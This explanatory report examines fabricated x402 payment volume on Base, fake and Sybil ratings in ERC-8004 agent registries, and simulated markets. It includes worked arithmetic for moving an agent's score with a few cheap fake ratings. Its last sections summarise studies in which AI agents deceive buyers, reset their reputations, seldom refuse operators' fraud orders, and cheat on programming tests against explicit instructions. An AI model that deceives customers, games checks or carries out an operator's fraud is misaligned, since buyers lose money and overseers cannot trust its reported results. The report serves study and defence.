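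The largest cluster is named after lnpay, a payment gateway that advertised the cluster's main receiving wallet under its own web address. A funding wallet started with $10,000 and sent $40 or $50 to each of 337 buyer wallets. The buyers made 31,551,433 payments to the receiving wallet, averaging 1.3 cents, and none to an outside seller. The receiving wallet took in $415,765 and sent $408,848 (98.34%) back to the funding wallet.

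Giving 337 wallets at least $40 each takes at least $13,480, so the $10,000 could not have covered them all unless some of it came back first. If the operator never added more money, the receiving wallet took in the original sum more than 41 times over. The $6,917 that didn't return to the funding wallet is 22 cents per thousand payments. The operator may not have lost even that, because the money could have paid a supplier or gone to another of the operator's wallets.

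Ling and colleagues measure this kind of recycling with an "inflation factor", which is the total number of payments a cluster makes divided by the number that reach outsiders. The factor is close to 1 for a cluster that mostly pays outsiders. A cluster called ainalyst made 8,884,277 payments internally and 1,139 to outsiders, so its factor is about 7,801. Four wallets did most of ainalyst's buying, and the receiving wallet would fund one of them and get its money back 16 seconds later.

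The ledger can't rule out an innocent explanation. Suppose a platform's customers pay it by card, and it gives each customer's agent a wallet funded from its treasury. The agents buy services from the platform, which returns the takings to the treasury to refill the wallets. On the ledger this would look very much like lnpay, although real customers had paid for real services. The researchers compare such payments to entries in the internal books of Stripe, a card-payment company, since nobody counts those entries as sales by merchants. They don't accuse operators of fraud for running internal clusters.

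The same doubt applies to t54, whose cluster made 29.5 million payments, but only 0.9% of them went to outsiders. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes t54 as a service that has handled more than 20 million agent transactions, each worth between 0.1 and 1 cent. About 70% of the buyers in t54's cluster made their first payment on the same day. This could happen if a script activated many fake buyers at once, or if a platform moved its existing customers to a new payment system. t54's customer invoices could show which explanation is right.

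Because a common funder alone is weak evidence, Ling and colleagues also recalculated the combined share of fictitious and internal payments, counting only internal clusters with a second sign of connection. The share fell from 84.98% to 72.38%. When they instead treated all of lnpay's payments as independent, it fell to 61.90%. The result therefore doesn't depend on one cluster, but some of the second signs are much stronger evidence than others. Money returning to its funder, as at lnpay, is hard to explain as ordinary shopping. For t54, the second signs were a shared starting day and a receiving wallet advertised on its own website, and an honest platform could easily have both.

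### How much could be independent commerce

The researchers estimate that between $187,861 and $20.3 million of the $44.1 million was independent commerce. The upper figure includes the $12.8 million of unattributed payments and the $7.4 million of internal payments, on the assumption that all the internal payments were real purchases. It excludes only the fictitious class.

The lower figure counts unattributed payments only if they reached a seller listed in the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services. It averages $671 a day over 280 days. The other $12.6 million of unattributed payments went to wallets that the catalogue doesn't list. Some of those wallets may belong to private services with real customers, and others may belong to people who are just moving money.

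Even the lower figure could be too high. An operator can withdraw money from an exchange to a new wallet and use it to buy from its own listed service. The payment will look independent. The three wallets that paid themselves had received their first money from two exchanges, Binance and Gate. If they had paid a separate wallet and returned the money through an exchange, the clustering rules would probably not have connected the paying wallets to the receiving one.

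The catalogue is a poor measure of demand. Its 25,163 listings on Base used only 811 receiving wallets, because two publishers had posted more than three quarters of the listings from templates. Those two publishers together earned about $2,234. Of the 811 wallets, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had earned less than $4. Listed services took in $13.3 million, but all except $187,861 was fictitious or internal.

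Ling and colleagues also tried to estimate how many unattributed buyers were fake. Seven people judged 500 buyers from summaries of their behaviour, and the researchers trained three statistical models on the 438 clear cases. For 87.8% of the 457,400 unattributed buyers, at least two of the three models flagged the buyer as fake.

The 87.8% figure deserves little weight. Each model flagged only 84% or 85% of the labelled buyers whom the judges considered fake, so the flag rate should be about 85% even if every unattributed buyer were fake. The unattributed buyers therefore probably differ from the labelled ones. The models also wrongly flagged 19% to 27% of the buyers whom the judges considered genuine, and the judges themselves may have mistaken honest automation for fraud. The researchers acknowledge that last risk and keep the 87.8% out of their main results.

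### Payments at night and wallets that stay

Fake buyers may still differ from real ones in the timing of their payments. Ling and colleagues scored each buyer with at least 50 payments on how strongly its activity varied over the day. A buyer that paid at the same rate at every hour scores 0. If the rate changes smoothly, a score of 0.79 means that it peaks at 179% of its average and falls to a low of 21%.

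| Buyers | Median daily variation | Active on only one day | Still active after four weeks, if active for more than one | Median time from first payment to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 0.08 | 2.13% | 94% | 220 days |
| Internal | 0.12 | 2.09% | 80% | 48 days |
| Unclustered buyers from listed services | 0.79 | 6.08% | 59% | 16 days |

A randomly chosen buyer from a listed service has higher daily variation than a randomly chosen fictitious buyer about 85% of the time, and higher than an internal buyer 78% of the time. Small samples can exaggerate the difference, since 50 payments at random times would score about 0.25 by chance. That is far below 0.79, so most of the gap is probably real. It suggests that people initiate much of the buying from listed services, either by typing each request or by starting an agent when they begin work.

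The score is much less useful for judging a single buyer. An honest agent that monitors prices all night will score close to 0, and an operator can raise a script's score by making it stop at midnight. The researchers also don't know whether the buyers from listed services are genuine, only that they couldn't link those buyers to an operator.

The other columns show that 73% of all x402 buyers on Base were active on only one day, compared with about 2% of fictitious and internal buyers. This suggests that disposable wallets are not the main sign of fraud. An operator who has set up and funded 337 wallets can keep using them, whereas real customers lose interest. Filtering out one-day wallets would discard many people who had tried a service once but remove almost none of the wallets in the suspicious clusters.

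### Free payments and the fall in January 2026

The researchers estimate that the network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to $355,583, about a quarter of a cent each, based on 39 payments sampled on a single day in June 2026. A larger sample of 612 payments, spread over the months and facilitators, gave $142,996, or about a tenth of a cent each. The second estimate is probably better, because most of the payments took place in late 2025, when fees were lower. It also makes GOAT Network's claim that the history can't be faked cheaply look even less plausible.

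Facilitators generally paid these fees for the operators, and Coinbase alone handled 64% of the payments. Ling and colleagues calculate, using the higher estimate, that facilitators spent $240,943 on payments by operators the researchers could name, most of it for traffic within clusters. The fee per fake job in the break-even condition was therefore close to zero, and an operator whose money came straight back had almost no reason to stop.

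On January 1, 2026, Coinbase began charging a fee per payment. Traffic dropped by about 684,000 payments a day, the largest lasting fall in the period. Even a small fee can make it much more expensive to cycle money through a closed loop. At a tenth of a cent per payment, for instance, lnpay's 31.6 million payments would have cost almost $32,000 in fees, more than four times the $6,917 that did not return. For an honest seller charging one cent, the same fee would have been 10% of the price.

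The timing is good evidence that the fee contributed to the fall, but not that it caused all of it. Some of the large clusters were shutting down in January anyway, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. Honest buyers may also have left because of the fee. A larger drop, of 1.8 million payments a day, came on November 28, when the three self-paying wallets stopped. That was more than a month before Coinbase began charging a fee.

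The number of buyers had been falling long before the fee. In October 2025, 175,234 wallets made an average of 23 payments each. By December only 46,791 wallets were buying, but they averaged 920 payments each. The total number of payments therefore grew rapidly, to 107 million in November and December combined. Growth in 2026 could also come from very few buyers. On June 9, one buyer began paying one seller and added about 395,000 payments a day.

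### Why TRM Labs and Chainalysis report different totals

Chainalysis, which traces crypto payments as TRM Labs does, counted about 138.5 million payments on Base by the end of September 2026, according to Ishtiaque (2026) in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*. Hodge reports that TRM Labs counted 198.9 million across three networks. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a lower count than either.

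| Count | Networks | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana | September 2025 to June 2026 | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| TRM Labs | Base, Solana and Polygon | From May 2025, published September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis | Base | To the end of September 2026 | 138.5 million | Not reported |
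| Visa | Mostly Base | From May 2025 to about spring 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million, "adjusted" |

Most of TRM Labs' higher count comes from including other networks. Ling and colleagues also counted payments on Solana, where payments carry no distinctive authorisation and their rule for identifying them is looser. Their combined total for Base and Solana is 186.2 million payments worth $53.2 million. TRM Labs covered one more network and published later, but its total value was slightly lower, so it must have used a different list of facilitators or a narrower rule for what counts as a payment.

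The Chainalysis count agrees with Ling's less well than it seems to. Ling's team found an average of 145,500 payments a day on Base in 2026. At that rate, their total would have reached about 151 million by the end of September, well above Chainalysis's 138.5 million. Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often* (2026) reports 8.7 million x402 transfers in one week of August, nearly five times the difference between Ling's June total and Chainalysis's September total. Either most of those transfers took place on other networks or the trackers counted different things.

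Chainalysis also reported signs that the spending was becoming routine. According to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the median wallet in late 2025 went 73 days after its first deposit before paying for anything. By the third quarter of 2026, that wait was down to 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. The article takes the repeat deposits as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work and not just trying the system out. That may be true of many wallets, but a closed loop produces the same pattern, because its operator has no reason to leave money idle and has to refill the buyers' wallets each time the money comes back.

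To remove doubtful payments, TRM Labs excluded wallets that paid themselves, large flows from only one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This reduced the total from $52.7 million to $25.6 million. If TRM Labs saw the same $23 million of self-payments on Base, excluding them accounts for about 85% of the reduction.

The minimum of ten buyers is easy to meet. lnpay's receiving wallet, with 337 buyers, would pass even though its money went in a circle, while a new seller with nine real customers would fail. Ling's test of where the money ends up is much better for finding fabricated work, although it requires far more tracing and can't follow money through an exchange.

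TRM Labs then estimated how much of the $25.6 million came from AI agents. Its looser test counted buyers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required buyers to stay active for months, and either to pay more than one seller or to appear in a public agent registry that follows the ERC-8004 standard. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the total, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that always buys the same service at the same price would look like a script and be left out.

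The $154,000 is close to Ling's lower figure of $187,861, but probably by coincidence. TRM Labs was estimating how much AI agents bought, while Ling's team was asking whether the buyer and seller were independent. A person's script that uses no AI makes a real purchase when it buys weather data from a stranger. Two AI agents with the same operator can pay each other varied prices for months, buy from a second seller that the operator also controls, and pass TRM Labs' stricter test without serving any outside customers.

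## Ratings of agents in the ERC-8004 registry

TRM Labs accepted an entry in a public agent registry as one sign that a buyer was a real AI agent. Registries that follow the ERC-8004 standard list anyone who pays the network fee. They also hold ratings meant to help agents choose between unfamiliar sellers. A fake rating can cost less than a third of a cent.

### Three registries and one rule

People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025, according to Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from a company that sells blockchain services. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and a few days later on two cheaper networks, Base and BNB Smart Chain (BSC). The standard defines three registries:

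- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry stores ratings.
- The validation registry would record independent checks of an agent's work, but its developers withdrew it for a redesign, so the official deployment has only the other two.

An agent's number in the registry is an NFT, so its owner can sell it and the ratings go with it. Newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model had to earn trust by accepting poor treatment at first, but a newcomer to this registry can buy a number that already has good ratings.

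A rating consists of a number, up to two tags that describe what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with more detail. Any wallet can rate any agent, except that an agent's owner and approved operators can't rate their own. An owner can get around this rule by using a new wallet. QuickNode, which runs a site for browsing the registries, tells developers to "Connect a different wallet" if their self-rating fails.

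As another safeguard, an earlier draft of the standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), let customers rate a seller only with the seller's permission. That would have kept out hostile strangers, but a seller could have approved its own Sybil identities and refused anyone likely to complain. A later draft from Ethereum kept this requirement but acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible. One participant in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, wanted to drop the requirement, arguing that it discouraged feedback without making it better. The live version doesn't require permission.

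### What the registries contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on the three networks up to May 13, 2026, and found 173,473 registrations.

| Network | Registered agents | With a valid file and a declared service | Rated agents | Reviewers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 1,559 | 618 | 3,058 |
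| BSC | 90,145 | 4% | 4,310 | 76 | 29,444 |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 28,592 | 3,073 | 122,798 |

An agent counts as having a service if its file lists one, whether or not the service works, so even these percentages may overstate the share of agents with a working service. The same description of an AI trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BSC.

An agent may be registered before it can do anything for innocent reasons. A company may want to reserve the identity, or a platform may register agents in bulk for its customers. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

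Many placeholders have ratings, which is harder to explain. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file at the end of the study, so a customer could not have learned from the registry what these agents did or how to hire them.

Xiong and colleagues argue that a score is usable only if the ratings measure the same thing, a few people can't swing the result, each rating reflects a real interaction, and manipulation costs more than it gains. They conclude that the registry currently meets none of these conditions.

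### Adding dollars to scores out of 100

The standard lets reviewers record almost any number. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures, typically around $1,600. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* explains that software can't easily work out an agent's sales from the ledger, so companies that process the agent's payments can publish the total as a rating. But an agent with nine ratings of 80 and one revenue report of $1,600 would then have an average rating of 232.

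Small values can also distort an agent's average rating. Some reviewers record a 1 to mean that an agent responded when contacted, so an agent with one rating of 100 and one of these checks has an average of 50.5. QuickNode ignores values outside 0 to 100, which removes most of the revenue figures but leaves the 1s.

Comparing only ratings with the same tag would help, and the standard allows it, but reviewers don't always use a tag the same way. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, and a quarter were 86 or higher, so some reviewers apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

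Xiong and colleagues also looked at 159 agents that claimed to be registered on both BSC and Base and had ratings on each. The agents' scores on the two networks had almost no correlation (0.05). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which left little variation to compare.

### How many ratings it takes to move a score

If a site uses the plain average and accepts any number, one rating is enough. To move an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a target *T*, a reviewer submits

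(*n* + 1) × *T* − *n* × *m*

If an agent has 20 ratings that average 75, a single new rating of 390 raises the average to 90 (21 × 90 − 20 × 75 = 390). A larger number of honest ratings offers no real protection, because the registry accepts numbers up to 1 followed by 38 zeros, positive or negative. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

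Suppose instead that the site counts only ratings from 0 to 100. The existing ratings fall short of the target by *n* × (*T* − *m*) points in total, and each new rating of 100 makes up 100 − *T* of them. The number of top ratings needed, rounded up, is therefore

*k* = *n* × (*T* − *m*) ÷ (100 − *T*)

In the same example, *k* is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. But few agents have as many as 20 ratings. Rated agents average two ratings on Ethereum, about four on Base and about seven on BSC. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent needs only one top rating to reach 90, the same number as an agent with a single rating of 80.

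Sabotage is easier than promotion when the target is high. A rating of 0 is 90 points below a target of 90, while a rating of 100 is only 10 points above it, so an honest seller needs nine perfect ratings to make up for one zero.

The median, the middle rating when all of them are in order, is less sensitive to extreme values. A rating of 390 counts as one rating on the high side, just as a rating of 91 would. To move the median far, a faker has to submit at least as many ratings as the honest customers on the other side. The table shows how many fake ratings two attacks would take.

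| Attack | Average, any number allowed | Average, only 0 to 100 allowed | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an agent with 20 ratings of 75 to at least 90 | 1 | 30 | 21 |
| Push an agent with 20 ratings of 95 below 90 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

The median is far better than the average at stopping sabotage. Limiting the range of ratings provides most of the protection against promotion, and in this example the limited average is harder to raise than the median. Neither method helps much when an agent has only one or two ratings.

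### What a fake rating costs

The median network fee for submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. The 30 fake ratings in the example would cost about eight cents on Base. At these prices, all 155,300 ratings on the three networks would have cost about $620.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a rating on Base with the x402 payments that agents received there. The median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times that cost. This median covers only agents with at least one payment that the researchers could trace to them. An agent's total payments also aren't its gain from faking ratings, since many of those sales would have happened anyway. Still, one extra sale at a cent would pay for three fake ratings.

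The sums involved were so small that few sellers had a commercial reason to produce tens of thousands of ratings. Some operators may have hoped for a future token giveaway, as many of Polymarket's traders did, or may have been testing software. The study doesn't establish a motive, or whether any customer lost money by trusting a fake rating.

### Ratings without a purchase

Reviewers can attach evidence of a transaction to a rating, but they rarely do. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all on BSC had neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task.

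Reviewers may have bought something but left the receipt out of their ratings, so the researchers checked whether reviewers on Base had ever signed the type of USDC payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Even those reviewers may have paid someone other than the agent they rated.

The remaining ratings may still be genuine. A reviewer might have used a free service or paid from a different wallet. Tags such as "contractrisk" suggest that many ratings on Base came from automated safety checks, which don't require a purchase. Such ratings can be honest and useful, but they don't show that the agent has a satisfied customer.

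### Reviewers with the same funder

To look for Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced which wallet first sent each reviewer the currency for network fees. They grouped reviewers whose money came from the same wallet, directly or through another reviewer, and matched groups across the three networks. Then they removed the grouped reviewers' ratings.

| Network | Reviewers in a group | Ratings they wrote | Rated agents left with no ratings | Median change in score for agents that kept some |
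|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% | Down 11.0 points |
| BSC | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% | Up 9.1 points |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% | Up 0.2 points |

The pattern on Ethereum looks like promotion. Grouped reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a declared service. Removing their ratings lowered the median score of the agents that still had ratings by 15.9 points. One group of nine reviewers wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and nearly nine in ten of those ratings were 100s.

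On BSC, scores rose after the grouped reviewers were removed, which means many of them had been lowering averages. Twenty wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about 74% of all the ratings on the network. Almost three quarters of these wallets' ratings were exactly 70, and someone trying to promote the agents would surely have chosen a higher number. The ratings seem more likely to have come from an automated testing program than from an attack on rivals, because one operator is unlikely to have 312 rivals. Even if the program was honest, readers would have mistaken one operator's opinion for the opinions of twenty reviewers.

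On Base, the grouped reviewers seem to have rated almost all the rated agents, including 98.5% of those with no registration file. The median change there was tiny, but some changes were larger, since the mean score rose by 5.2 points.

Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are automated contracts, but cryptocurrency exchanges usually send withdrawals from ordinary wallets. Unlike Ling's and La Morgia's teams, Xiong's team describes no step to avoid grouping an exchange's customers together. If 60 strangers had withdrawn their first ether from the same exchange wallet, the team's rule would flag all 60.

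It would also flag the customers of an app that gave each new user a few cents for network fees. The standard lets services pay the fees for their users' reviews, which Singh counts as an advantage, so more apps may make similar arrangements.

Nobody has measured how many of the flagged reviewers are innocent, but the number of ratings they wrote gives some indication. On Ethereum, they averaged fewer than three each, while the other reviewers averaged about 11. Disposable wallets could account for this, but ordinary customers also write few ratings, so the 73.5% probably includes many honest people. Flagged reviewers averaged about 41 ratings each on Base and about 630 on BSC, which is much harder to explain as ordinary customer activity.

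The rule also misses some suspicious groups. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract, and each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100. The 800 ratings would have cost about $2 in total. All but one of the wallets stopped transacting afterward. This pattern looks more like fabricated work than most shared funding does, but the rule doesn't count money that comes from a contract.

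Repeated text is another clue. In QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a reviewer gave an agent on Base 100 points with the comment "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." The next day, according to QuickNode, a different agent on Ethereum received 100 points and the same comment. The comment has nothing to do with either agent, so both reviewers probably used a template, which could have come from a shared tool rather than a shared operator.

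### Receipts that don't prove independence

Singh recommends relying on reviews from known clients or reviews with proof of payment, and never on unfiltered averages. Xiong and colleagues tested whether reviews with proof of payment were more reliable. On Base, flagged reviewers had written 713 of the 770 ratings with such proof (92.6%), the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

Most of the receipts are probably genuine. The researchers report that 668 of the ratings contained payment codes leading to real payments, all into the escrow account of Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol. But they also explain that the registry never checks the receipts, so a reviewer can invent one.

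The receipts don't show who ultimately got the money, because every ACP sale paid through x402 goes through the same escrow account and the deposit doesn't identify the seller. The reviewers might have been buying from themselves, or they might have been real ACP customers whose platform funded their wallets.

Xiong and colleagues want the registry to verify that the reviewer's payment reached the rated agent's own wallet before the rating. This check would catch invented receipts and payments to the wrong seller, but not a closed loop of payments. At the network fees Ling's team measured, each transfer in such a loop would add only about a tenth of a cent to the cost of a rating.

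### The standard's defence

The standard has never presented the plain average as a measure of trust. Ethereum's draft warns that results are open to Sybil attacks unless the user filters them by reviewer, and says specialist services are expected to work out which reviewers to trust. The live version calculates an average only after the user supplies a list of reviewers. Singh reports that the registry has no official score because people who discussed the proposal feared that a single number would invite gaming and monopoly.

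This deals well with the attack that used a rating of 390, which only works against a calculation that the standard already advises against, but it does little about the lack of evidence. A specialist service needs some basis for deciding whom to believe, and about 99% of the ratings don't provide one. Xiong and colleagues report that the expected services for judging reviewers have not yet appeared. The company Helixa calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but they help only its users.

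### Six proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the registries. Most would also cost honest agents or their customers something.

| Change | What it would prevent | Who else might suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail | Placeholders that look like working agents | A working agent whose file is temporarily unavailable |
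| Give each tag a unit and a permitted range | Revenue figures and extreme numbers in averages | Developers who need a new kind of measurement |
| Use a median or trimmed average, limit each reviewer's influence, and give more weight to scores with many evidence-backed reviewers | One rating or one busy reviewer deciding a score | New sellers, and regular customers whose repeat ratings count for less |
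| Require evidence of a payment or a checked task | Ratings from wallets that never dealt with the agent | Free services, and customers who pay by other means |
| Make a rating cost more as its influence grows | Cheap manipulation of valuable agents | Honest customers, who would have to pay more to leave a review |
| Limit the combined influence of wallets with the same funder | Many buyers under one operator | Customers of the same exchange or app |

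The limit on each reviewer would curb repeat ratings like those of one reviewer on Base, who rated the same agent 1,181 times. But an operator could spread those ratings over 1,181 wallets, so the limit works only if opening or funding another wallet costs something. The limit on each funder would force the operator to find separate sources of money. Under the study's current grouping rule, though, it might also make 60 strangers who funded their wallets from the same exchange share the influence of a single reviewer. Exempting known exchange wallets would avoid this, but operators could then use exchanges to fund their fake reviewers.

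The researchers also advise against carrying ratings between networks until each network's ratings are reliable, since an operator could otherwise build a reputation where faking ratings is cheapest and use it elsewhere. They shared their findings with the Ethereum team and revised the paper after receiving the team's comments. In September 2026, Singh still described the standard as a draft whose interfaces might change.

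*AgentValve* (October 2026) cites the study and proposes limiting how much trust an operator can gain by adding identities. Suppose honest agents are together willing to risk $5 on an operator's first identity. If the operator creates a thousand more and has them all vouch for one another, the whole group still has only $5 of outside trust. An honest newcomer whom nobody trusts yet would have no outside trust.

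## Experiments in which AI agents faked goods or results

Experiments can show whether an AI model thought up a scheme or carried out an operator's orders, because the researchers know what they told each agent. A public ledger doesn't show this. In the experiments below, agents lied to customers, approved work they hadn't checked and cheated on tests, sometimes against explicit instructions. Agents sold under several names at once only where researchers had arranged it. No agent invented customers to buy from itself, but none of the experiments gave agents the means to do so.

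Few models object when an operator asks for fraud. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put ten agents on a simulated social network with 100 ordinary users. They told the agents that they belonged to a malicious group and should earn as much as possible from fraudulent posts. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but no other model refused more than 0.3% of the time. Agents running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of the users, and those running on GPT-4o defrauded 4%. The users were all copies of one model, so these figures are a poor guide to how many people would fall for the same posts. Newer models may also refuse more often. But an operator running a closed loop should probably expect even less resistance from its agents, because buying a weather forecast looks far more innocent than asking a stranger for money.

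### One car dealer with nine names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which language models played 12 sellers and 12 buyers. In some runs, a single dishonest dealer controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. The researchers required all of these sellers to sell cars in poor condition and advertise them as being in better condition.

Each false identity wrote in one of five styles (formal, casual, technical, brief or detailed), so listings for equally bad cars didn't sound alike. Each also had its own reputation, the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When that share fell below 0.3, the dealer replaced the identity with a new one that had a reputation of 0.8. Buyers saw up to five listings at a time, could buy at most one car per round, and learned its true condition only afterwards.

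A mint car was worth $50,000 to a buyer and a poor one $5,000. Mint cars cost at least $42,500, so buying one gained the buyer at most $7,500. Paying $45,000 for a poor car lost the buyer $40,000, more than the buyer could gain from five mint cars.

The buyers avoided most of the bad cars. With three false identities among the 12 sellers, deceptive sales made up less than 5% of revenue, and with nine they made up 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model. But bids also fell from about ten per round to six, perhaps partly because buyers were suspicious and partly because only three honest sellers were left. In the runs with six false identities, buyers running on Gemini lost heavily overall.

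Reputation scores would have helped buyers more if buyers had used them consistently. Honest sellers had nearly perfect scores, while those of the dealer's false identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. All the votes behind these scores came from customers who had bought a car. The dealer could easily have closed the gap if its identities had been able to buy from and rate one another, as wallets can in the ERC-8004 registry.

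Karten and colleagues tried two ways of making buyers more careful. The simpler one was to instruct them to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed condition, check the seller's reputation and remember that some sellers lie. With six false identities, this instruction cut those identities' share of revenue by about 30% and brought the buyers close to breaking even.

The other was to train a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for spotting the false sellers and getting good value. As it improved, the researchers raised the number of false identities from three to about seven. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, so it had most of the skill before training. The trained model also scored 0.79 on a combined measure of market health, up from 0.47 and higher than any of the 19 other models. But that measure includes a separate market in which firms compete on price,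 and much of the improvement must have come from that market.

The trained buyer learned to recognise bad offers but not which sellers shared an operator, because the simulation hid the sellers' names. It also practised against sellers that didn't learn, whereas a real operator would presumably rewrite its listings once they stopped selling.

### Sellers who were free to lie

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, in which sellers could choose whether to deceive buyers. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Only the sellers knew a product's quality before it was sold.

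The researchers gave sellers one objective, to maximise profit, and told them they could advertise any quality regardless of what they had made. They didn't tell any seller to lie, but the instructions listed the profit from each choice. A high-quality product advertised honestly earned $4, a low-quality one advertised honestly earned $1, and a low-quality one advertised as high-quality earned $6.

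In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, sellers could also stake $8 on a claim of high quality, and lost the money if a buyer successfully challenged it. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Result per run | Ratings only | Ratings and staked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 46 (13%) | 14 (3%) |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
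| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

GPT-4o lied much less than it had a financial incentive to. Each seller could afford to make nine low-quality products a round, and if the ten sellers had passed all of them off as high-quality, they would have earned $5,400 over the run, more than four times what they actually earned. One possible reason is that the instructions said better ratings might attract more buyers.

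Ratings made no difference to sales because the buyers could afford everything on offer and bought it all. The experiment therefore shows that some sellers lie when a bad rating doesn't reduce their sales, but it can't show whether ratings would restrain them in a market where customers avoid badly rated sellers.

The staked claims seem to have discouraged fakes mainly through the threat of losing the stake. Sellers earned $84 from the 14 remaining fakes, or exactly $6 each, so no seller appears to have lost a stake on any of them. Perhaps sellers staked nothing on their false claims, or buyers didn't challenge them, or the published totals leave out the penalties. The threat was less effective when the researchers posted a message about a price war in the sellers' chat. Sellers then averaged eight fakes with staked claims and ten without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

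Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their plans every round. All of them said they would sell low-quality goods in a final round if their reputation was about to be deleted, and in 63% of answers, sellers favoured dropping a bad name and starting again. These answers should be read with some caution, because the researchers told sellers in the question about names that they had many bad reviews from past fraud, whether or not they did. The researchers also asked if sellers would cut their prices to build a reputation, which the market didn't allow.

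The sellers' behavior is better evidence. They reset their reputations about 11 times per run, or roughly once per seller. This is the name-changing that Friedman and Resnick modelled. The agents chose to do it themselves, although the researchers had listed it as an available action.

### How far these markets resemble real ones

Simulations like these are good for comparing rules, because researchers can run the same market with and without staked claims more cleanly than any real marketplace could. The simulations are much worse for predicting how much fraud to expect, because the researchers choose the profit from lying, the number of dishonest sellers and the price of a new name, which was zero in both simulations. The samples are also small, with three runs per setting in Agent Bazaar and five in TruthMarketTwin.

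A model may also behave differently when its instructions imply that nobody can be hurt. The instructions in TruthMarketTwin described the market as a simulation. This may have made GPT-4o lie more, as if it were playing a game, or less, as if it were being tested.

*Market Design Interventions* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) removes part of this doubt with an experiment in which 250 people took part in about 5,000 rounds of product sales. AI sellers deceived human buyers too, and staked claims again reduced the deception, so the basic result doesn't depend on the buyers being AI.

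But neither simulation included fake customers. All the buyers were independent of the sellers, and the harm came from bad goods. An operator like the one behind Revenue Cell on Agoragentic can supply its own buyers, who never complain. A buyer trained in Agent Bazaar to avoid overpriced cars would have no reason to avoid a seller with decent goods and a thousand invented sales.

### Cheating against instructions

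*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents cheat when told not to. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests for each problem expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer to pass the test. This fabricated success resembles a fake sale, because an automatic check records an achievement that is no use to anyone.

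Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. The rows below come from several of them, so small differences mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, while working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

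The statement about acceptance was enough to start the cheating. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty team record without the statement. So agents fabricate results without anyone arranging it, but how often depends heavily on what the operator says will count as success. A marketplace makes a similar statement when it announces a reward for recorded sales.

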